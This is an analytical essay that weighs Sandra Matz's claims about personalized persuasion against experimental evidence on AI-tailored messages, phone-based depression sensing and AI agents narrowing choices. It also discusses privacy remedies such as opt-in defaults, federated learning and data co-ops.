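*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of moving people toward its side than a human opponent without it.

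That figure combines the effect of using an AI with the effect of having the data. GPT-4 without the data was not clearly better than a human. The two estimates together suggest that the data raised its odds by about half, but the evidence for that difference is much weaker (P = 0.04). The same data did not measurably help human opponents. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports another figure from the study, 64.4%, as GPT-4's "success rate", but it is the chance that GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than a human, excluding ties.

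Other political experiments found no advantage for tailoring. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a message works better when it fits the listener, and whether it works better when people think hard about it. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that AI did get people to moderate their views, but that customized messages and conversations did no better than a single basic argument.

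Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that tailored political messages to people's self-reported demographics, and they also found no benefit from tailoring, as reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Matz and Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, published a response. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in October 2024 with *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, which discusses how to measure such effects robustly.

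*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is the largest test, covering 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training and better instructions made AI more persuasive, much more than personalization did. This supports Matz's worry about persuasive AI but weakens her explanation of why it persuades, because a model can persuade people well while knowing almost nothing about them.

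*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) shows why the choice of comparison matters. It reports two studies, with 658 and 642 Americans, who could donate part of a ten-cent bonus to cancer charities. Each person read some appeals written for people of their own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some written for a different sort of person, and some generic ones.

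In the first study, tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, against 11.1% for generic appeals, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. But readers rated the AI's tailored appeals about the same as its generic ones, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, and rated mismatched appeals lower, at 4.55. If Caffier and colleagues had left out the generic appeals, tailoring would have seemed to make the AI more persuasive, when in fact mismatching had lowered the ratings.

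*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes the experiment that best supports Matz's side. Researchers used demographics and psychological traits to choose issue advertisements for each group, and the chosen messages did up to 70% better than the best single message, which is the comparison that matters most to an advertiser. But the researchers had tested which messages appealed to which group, so the result does not show that a marketer or chatbot could guess the right message from a personality profile.

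Perla, Maran and colleagues (2025) combined 41 studies in *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* and reached a much harsher conclusion. They found that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, and that messages tailored to personality have negligible effects on behavior. Once they allowed for flaws in the studies, the effect of the whole process, from data to changed behavior, was close to zero. This directly challenges Matz's claim about power. It does not rule out that tiny effects across millions of people could be profitable, or that tailoring could work when based on something more telling than personality, such as a recent search for a divorce lawyer.

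A more personal style doesn't reliably change behavior either. The paper *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it asked for donations. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently affect their donations.

### Teeny and Matz in 2026

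Matz returned to the subject with Teeny, her coauthor on the ChatGPT study. Their review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (Teeny and Matz, 2026), offers a framework for sorting the research by where the personal information comes from, what kind it is, how complex the tailoring is, and how the message reaches people.

The framework helps explain why studies are hard to compare. In the 2024 experiments, ChatGPT worked from one personality trait and wrote a single fixed text. In the debates, GPT-4 had six demographic facts and could answer objections. A result from one setting may not hold in the other, and neither setting tests a chatbot that has talked with someone for months. At least in the authors' summary, the framework does not sort studies by what the tailored message was compared with, although differences in that comparison account for much of the disagreement.

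Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the business school's account of the article, is more cautious about the present than Matz's interviews are. It describes a fully personalized online world as "not here yet" and notes that too much tailoring may strike people as creepy. It also says AI is currently more useful for choosing whom to show an advertisement than for personalizing the message. Yet it says the common theme of the research is that individualized messages beat generic ones, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Argyle, Hackenburg and Perla.

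The article is as dramatic about the future as anything Matz told Kawasaki. Teeny speaks of "the industrialization of influence" and imagines an AI browser that shows a shopper a few options out of hundreds, leaving only the illusion of choice. The article quotes only Teeny, so it is a poor guide to whether Matz has become more cautious. In the summary of their joint article, Teeny and Matz are more restrained, writing of the "potential" of generative AI and "important gaps" in what researchers know. In the interview, Matz spoke of power over behavior as something that already follows from understanding people.

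## How she weighs benefits against dangers, and what she proposes

Matz tells audiences about helpful uses of psychological targeting as well as dangerous ones.

### Saving, mental health and hotels

Her favorite example of a benefit is a study of saving that she published in 2023 with Joe Gladstone and Robert Farrokhnia. They worked with SaverLife, which helps low-income Americans save. SaverLife challenged people with less than $100 in savings to save another $100 in four weeks. Its creative team wrote messages for different personalities. Agreeable people read that saving would protect their loved ones, while competitive people read that it would put them ahead.

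Matz said on Hidden Brain that about 11% of people doubled their savings when the messages fitted their personality, 60% better than with the messages SaverLife had refined over several years. That would put the success rate of the old messages at about 7%, so tailoring helped roughly four more people in every hundred. This is a far larger effect than in her beauty campaign, which produced one extra sale per 19,000 people.

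However, the study measured the gain against the old messages, not against the best single new one, so some of it may have come from better writing. The study also didn't test whether data can reveal what motivates a saver. When the Hidden Brain host summed up the study as reading personalities from digital footprints, Matz answered "Exactly." But in the Coaching for Leaders episode *How Leaders Can Use the Algorithms for Good, with Sandra Matz*, she explained that the researchers had asked users to fill in personality questionnaires, with their consent.

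She is also hopeful about using phones to catch depression early. People becoming depressed often withdraw, which makes it harder to ask for help. A phone could detect that its owner is leaving the house less, moving less and making fewer calls, and prompt them to check in with someone. It could also alert a relative or friend whom the owner had chosen in advance. Matz compares this to a smoke alarm and stresses that it is not a diagnosis, since the person may just be on vacation.

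Her own research shows how hard it is to build such an alarm. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Matz co-wrote, tested whether phone location records could distinguish people with at least mild depressive symptoms from people with none. When comparing one person from each group, the model gave the person with symptoms the higher risk score 82% of the time among 57 students, but only 57% of the time among 5,262 people across the United States. Guessing would achieve 50%. Predictions based on age, gender and other demographic facts were slightly better, at 59%. Training separate models for more similar groups, such as young people in cities, didn't solve the problem.

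Suppose the risk scores in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, and the alarm is set to go off for one in ten people without symptoms. It would catch about half of the students with symptoms, but only about 15% of people with symptoms in the national sample. When Matz described her location research on Hidden Brain, she warned about errors but didn't mention this drop.

But the study compared people with one another, whereas Matz proposes comparing people with their own usual behavior, which may work better. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies that followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks. Six found that data from phones or wearable devices could predict depressive episodes or the severity of symptoms, and predictions were more accurate when researchers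 fitted models to individuals or combined several kinds of data. But an alarm has to detect whether patients are getting worse, relapsing or recovering, and only one study could do this.

Ringwald, King and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Smartphone Sensors for Detecting Psychopathology*, followed 557 adults for 15 days and linked behavior recorded by their phones to six broad kinds of mental health problem. But the evidence is still thin for a product that millions of people might use. According to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, the typical study of phone sensing has about 60 participants, and only 2% of studies test their model on an outside group. Matz's proposal is most promising for people who know they are prone to depression and choose to switch the alarm on.

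Matz's case for therapy chatbots starts with a shortage of therapists. She says there are 13 professionals for every 100,000 people looking for help, though that figure is more plausible as a ratio to the whole population. On Hidden Brain she described a woman who was badly injured in a car accident and lost her bakery. Unable to afford a car or a therapist, the woman began using the chatbot Wysa, at first occasionally and then several times a day. Matz believes it significantly improved her mental health. She would still prefer a human therapist where one is available, but says chatbots are "certainly better than not having any care at all." One woman's recovery can't establish that, because she might have improved anyway, and a chatbot that gives bad advice in a crisis could be worse than no care.

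Matz has also used data from a student app to predict who might drop out of university. She likes that the model can suggest why a student is at risk. A student who can't find information needs different help from one who has no friends. Administrators would still have to ask the student what is wrong. A student who sends few messages may be working nights, and inviting them to social events wouldn't solve the problem.

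Matz uses the Hilton campaign as her model of how a company should behave. When she was a doctoral student, the hotel chain invited customers to connect their social media profiles and receive a "traveler profile" with vacation recommendations. She told Kawasaki that the University of Cambridge ran the algorithm and that Hilton never saw the data. Customers knew what they were sharing and what they would get in return. They could refuse and still book a room, which makes their consent more meaningful than a click on a cookie banner. Matz says the campaign was good for Hilton's business, but she gives no figures and doesn't say whether the recommendations improved anyone's vacation.

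### Whether personalization makes people boring

Matz told Kawasaki that, apart from manipulation, her biggest worry about generative AI is that "it's going to make us so boring." She explains this using what psychologists call exploitation and exploration. Going back to a restaurant you like is exploitation, while trying a new one is exploration, which risks a bad meal for the chance of finding a new favorite. Google Maps gets people to their destination so efficiently that they never discover a nice coffee shop by getting lost. Matz thinks most personalization works this way, because a system designed to please people has little reason to take risks.

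She predicts both that each person's choices will become narrower and that people will become more like one another. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *The Basic B**** Effect* by letting AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, choose for people. In the first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. In the second, 348 people and an agent based on GPT-5-mini chose movies, books and podcasts from the same lists of 150. Some agents had no information about the person, while others had a personal profile, which in the second study came from the person's ChatGPT history.

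The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the human ones, in standard deviations. A minus sign means the agents' choices were more popular or less varied. "Variety of character" refers to the personalities of the pages' followers in the first study and to the content of the items in the second.

| Measure | Facebook pages: generic agent | Facebook pages: personalized agent | Movies, books and podcasts: generic agent | Movies, books and podcasts: personalized agent |
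|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual choices | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Variety of character | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agents favored popular choices, as Matz predicted, and in the second study they did so overwhelmingly. The personalized agents narrowed people's choices somewhat, but in the second study they chose less popular items than the people themselves did. The results don't support the claim that AI makes everyone both narrower and more alike, because personalizing an agent reduces the sameness but adds to the narrowing.

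Less popular choices aren't necessarily more personal. Matz and her coauthors measured how unusual each item was by its popularity in the outside world, so an agent that recommended the same obscure film to everyone would score well. They found that people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. The exception was agents that had seen the person's other choices in the same field, such as movies. These agents followed individual differences better but reduced variety more.

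Another result fits poorly with the Google Maps example. Before the agents made their choices, the researchers had ChatGPT sort the lists for some participants, who then chose for themselves. The sorting barely changed how unusual or varied their choices were. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about letting AI make decisions than about getting suggestions from it. However, the participants made all their choices in one session, and years of suggestions might have more effect.

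Matz and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who used language models produced creative work that was more alike. Those people could still reject or rewrite what the AI gave them, so having a human make the final decision doesn't always prevent sameness.

Matz has a different worry about films. In Columbia Magazine, she imagined asking AI for a James Bond movie with her favorite actors and a plot made for her. She might love it but would have nobody to discuss it with. She says this could also make people boring, but here the problem is that they would have too little in common. Giving everyone more distinctive entertainment would make that problem worse.

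### Children who argue with chatbots

On Top Traders Unplugged, Matz worried that if children mostly talk to chatbots, the next generation will lose the ability to get into a fight and "still come out somewhat okay on the other side." A chatbot speaks to children in their own style and stays polite when it disagrees, while another child in the playground may push them over.

She presented this as a concern and cited no study. It depends on chatbots being "the only thing that kids interact with," but most children who use them also have classmates and siblings. The more realistic question is how much time with other children the chatbots replace. Researchers would have to follow children over several years to find out, because a simple comparison could be misleading if children who already find conflict difficult prefer to talk to a chatbot.

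### Old data and new leaders

Some of Matz's students say they don't care about privacy because they have nothing to hide. She answers that "data is permanent and leadership isn't," so records that seem harmless today could harm them later. When the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, she says, American women realized overnight that their searches, location records and period-tracking apps could be used against them.

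Her most powerful example is Nazi Germany, but she gets the dates wrong. She told Kawasaki that Germany "was a democracy in 1938" and wasn't one the next year. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and had destroyed German democracy by that summer.

The argument still holds after the correction, but it applies to fewer records. Matz says the fate of Jewish communities across Europe "totally depended" on whether the census recorded religion, because officials could then use city hall records to find Jews. She argues that information collected for harmless reasons can pass to people who will use it to kill. That fits records from before 1933, but by 1938 the Nazis had been in power for five years and could collect whatever they wanted. The countries Germany later invaded are better examples, since an occupier could take over an elected government's files within days. "Totally" is also too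 strong, because a regime without a list can still pay informers or force people to register.

Matz adds that a government today wouldn't need a census, since it could predict religion or sexual orientation from other data. Many of the predictions would be wrong, but a persecutor may not care, and people the algorithm misidentified would be in danger too.

Some data stay dangerous longer than others. A shopping list soon reveals little about anyone, while a genetic test or a record of an abortion can matter for life. Her argument is therefore a better reason to avoid storing sensitive facts than to avoid storing anything.

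### Predictions that cost people jobs

Matz also worries that companies will use predictions to refuse people jobs and loans. She told Kawasaki about a man with bipolar disorder who answered an employer's personality test honestly. His high neuroticism score ruled him out of jobs dealing with customers, and she said companies passed the result on to one another, so he couldn't retake the test. Kawasaki asked whether the man should have lied. Matz said she probably would have, and that refusing to answer tends to look worse than giving the worst answer.

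Matz acknowledges that no algorithm predicted this man's personality from his data. She uses the story to show that prediction could be worse than a test, because people at least know when they are taking a test. They can't correct an algorithm's mistake if they never see how it rated them.

But correcting mistakes wouldn't have helped this man, because the test described him accurately. The employers wronged him by treating the score as proof that he couldn't do the work. Matz similarly says psychologists designed personality tests to suggest jobs that might suit people, not to exclude them. She didn't name an employer or lender that rejects people based on personality predicted from their digital footprints, so her examples don't show how common the practice is.

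### Why she no longer trusts vigilance

Matz told Coaching for Leaders that watching her own behavior had made her more pessimistic about giving people information and control. Although she has thought about privacy almost every day for 10 or 15 years, she still accepts cookies and permissions without reading them because she doesn't have the time or energy. Managing everything properly would be a full-time job. She does check what phone apps ask for, since a weather app has no need for her photographs. In her masterclass for The WIE Suite, she compared current rules to giving people "a small boat in a stormy sea."

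Even people with time to read every privacy policy face other obstacles. Kawasaki asked Matz why she uses WhatsApp when Signal protects more information about who is talking to whom, and she said that not many of her friends are on Signal. People also can't escape data collection by leaving social media, because they still carry phones, pay by card and walk past cameras, and data brokers sell information about them cheaply.

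### Better defaults and more control

Matz's first proposal is that companies should collect data only from customers who opt in. Companies now usually collect it unless customers opt out, so the change would let people's laziness protect them. A company would then have to show that sharing data makes its product better. She thinks YouTube could persuade her to opt in, because she tried switching off its record of what she watches and couldn't find a video quickly when her son was crying.

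The host of Top Traders Unplugged objected that this sounds like cookie banners, which people accept because they want to get to the website. Matz agreed that it would fail if companies could refuse service to everyone who said no. She would require them to make the most private choice the most prominent button, and she said regulators and competitors would have to deal with companies that still withheld their services. Her answer about YouTube shows another limit, which is that even if people opt in because a service is useful, the company still collects data that its next chief executive would inherit.

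She also supports stronger antitrust enforcement and more protection from data brokers, which she treats as a danger that already exists, whoever is in power. She told Kawasaki about a New Jersey judge whose son was murdered by a man from one of her past cases. The man had used brokers' data to find her. President Biden later signed a law protecting judges' information, and Matz asks why everyone else shouldn't have the same protection.

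Companies can also plan for bad leaders. A friend at Apple told Matz about the "evil Steve test," in which product teams imagine that a chief executive with completely different values takes over tomorrow. If they would no longer feel comfortable collecting the data, they redesign the product. The test fits her argument about permanence, but it depends on current leaders wanting to use it.

Kawasaki was tired of getting news about wrestling and advertisements for trucks, and wanted companies to understand him better. Matz suggested letting people see and correct their profiles. She also suggested letting them switch between a mode that gives them what they usually like and an "explorer mode" that shows them something different.

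Explorer mode could also let people see the news feed of someone unlike them, such as a 50-year-old Republican farmer in Ohio. Matz admits that few people would use it often and that it might disgust users rather than make them sympathetic. By her own reasoning about laziness, a switch that people have to find and press won't do much to broaden their choices. Services would probably do better to mix in some unfamiliar things by default and let people turn them off.

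Letting people correct their profiles would help protect them from hidden predictions if employers and lenders had to allow it too. But a corrected profile makes a person easier to target, and checking dozens of profiles would add work for people who already don't read the terms and conditions.

### Federated learning

The remedy Matz is most enthusiastic about is federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. She has explained it with YouTube, Netflix and medical research. For video recommendations it works like this:

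1. The company sends its current model to each user's phone.
2. The phone trains the model on what its owner has watched. The viewing history stays on the phone.
3. The phone sends back the changes to the model.
4. The company combines the changes from many phones and sends out the improved model.

Matz compares the changes to the coefficients in a regression, the numbers that say how strongly one thing predicts another. A common way to combine them is to take an average that gives more weight to phones with more data. If phone k has nₖ examples and arrives at the coefficient wₖ, the new shared coefficient is

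w = Σ nₖwₖ / Σ nₖ.

Suppose one phone calculates from 100 examples that the link between watching cartoons and watching children's songs is 0.2, and another calculates from 300 examples that it is 0.6. The shared value becomes (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5. The company can then recommend videos better without seeing either viewing history.

Matz overstated the protection when she told the Top Traders host that the company would then know nothing about the underlying data. If one phone's update sharply strengthens the link between cartoons and children's songs, the company could infer that the phone's owner probably has a small child. Companies can reduce this risk by adding random noise to the updates or by using encryption that reveals only their total, but they have to build in those protections.

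She says Apple trains Siri this way, sending the model to people's phones instead of collecting their speech. Kawasaki asked how anyone would know if Tim Cook's successor changed the policy. Matz answered that the change would be public, so people could decide whether to keep using Apple's products. She worries most about the data a company has already collected, and a new chief executive couldn't misuse recordings Apple had never stored.

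The second part of her answer is convincing. The first part holds only if the company would announce the change or someone would notice it, but users can't easily see what their phones send. She told Columbia Magazine that people wouldn't have to trust companies if the law required federated learning, but that's true only if independent inspectors can check what the software does.

Matz thinks many companies would benefit because they could offer the same personalization without paying to protect a huge store of data from hackers. Companies that sell data would have little reason to join them.

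Federated learning offers the same personalization, which is also its main weakness. It helps with the permanence of data because it leaves less for a thief or a new government to take. It does nothing about narrow choices, since the phone recommends the same videos as before. A model on the phone can still work out that its owner is anxious and show them an advertisement that exploits it. An employer could even ask applicants to let their phones calculate and send only a personality score. A hostile government could order a company to send out a model that looks for signs of religion and reports what it finds. Federated learning only controls where the data are, so people also need rules about how the predictions may be used.

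### Data co-ops

Matz proposes data co-ops. Members own the co-op, pool their data and hire experts to manage the data. She says a co-op has a legal duty to act in its members' interest, similar to the duty some financial institutions owe their clients.

Her main example is a Swiss health co-op that studies multiple sclerosis, a disease whose course depends on genes, medical history and environment in ways doctors poorly understand. Because one patient's records reveal little, the co-op combines data from many patients and from healthy people for comparison. As Matz describes it, the co-op can then tell a patient's doctor which treatment has helped others with similar symptoms, and ask the doctor to report how it went. Patients benefit directly instead of giving their data to a drug company and perhaps paying a very high price for the resulting drug.

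This could be valuable, but pooled records don't easily show which treatment works best. If doctors give a stronger drug to sicker patients, for example, the drug will look worse than it is. The co-op's suggestions would be good starting points for a doctor or a clinical trial, rather than proof.

Kawasaki objected that a medical co-op does nothing about the traces he leaves with Apple and social media companies. Matz replied that Europeans, who have the right to obtain their data, could pool their Facebook data and threaten to leave together unless the company adopted something like federated learning. Facebook can ignore one person more easily than ten million. Leaving as a group would also solve her own problem with Signal, since people's friends would move with them. But members would have to be willing to leave, and most find the service convenient.

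The Top Traders host had tried to join a data co-op but couldn't find one. Matz said they are hard to start because hundreds or thousands of people have to organize, usually without anyone making money from it. She likes a suggestion by Sandy Pentland of MIT that credit unions could take on the job, since they already have members who trust them. Her warning about new leaders would also apply to a co-op that stores everyone's medical records in one place. She would like co-ops to use federated learning, so that members could learn from one another's data without handing it all to whoever runs the co-op next.
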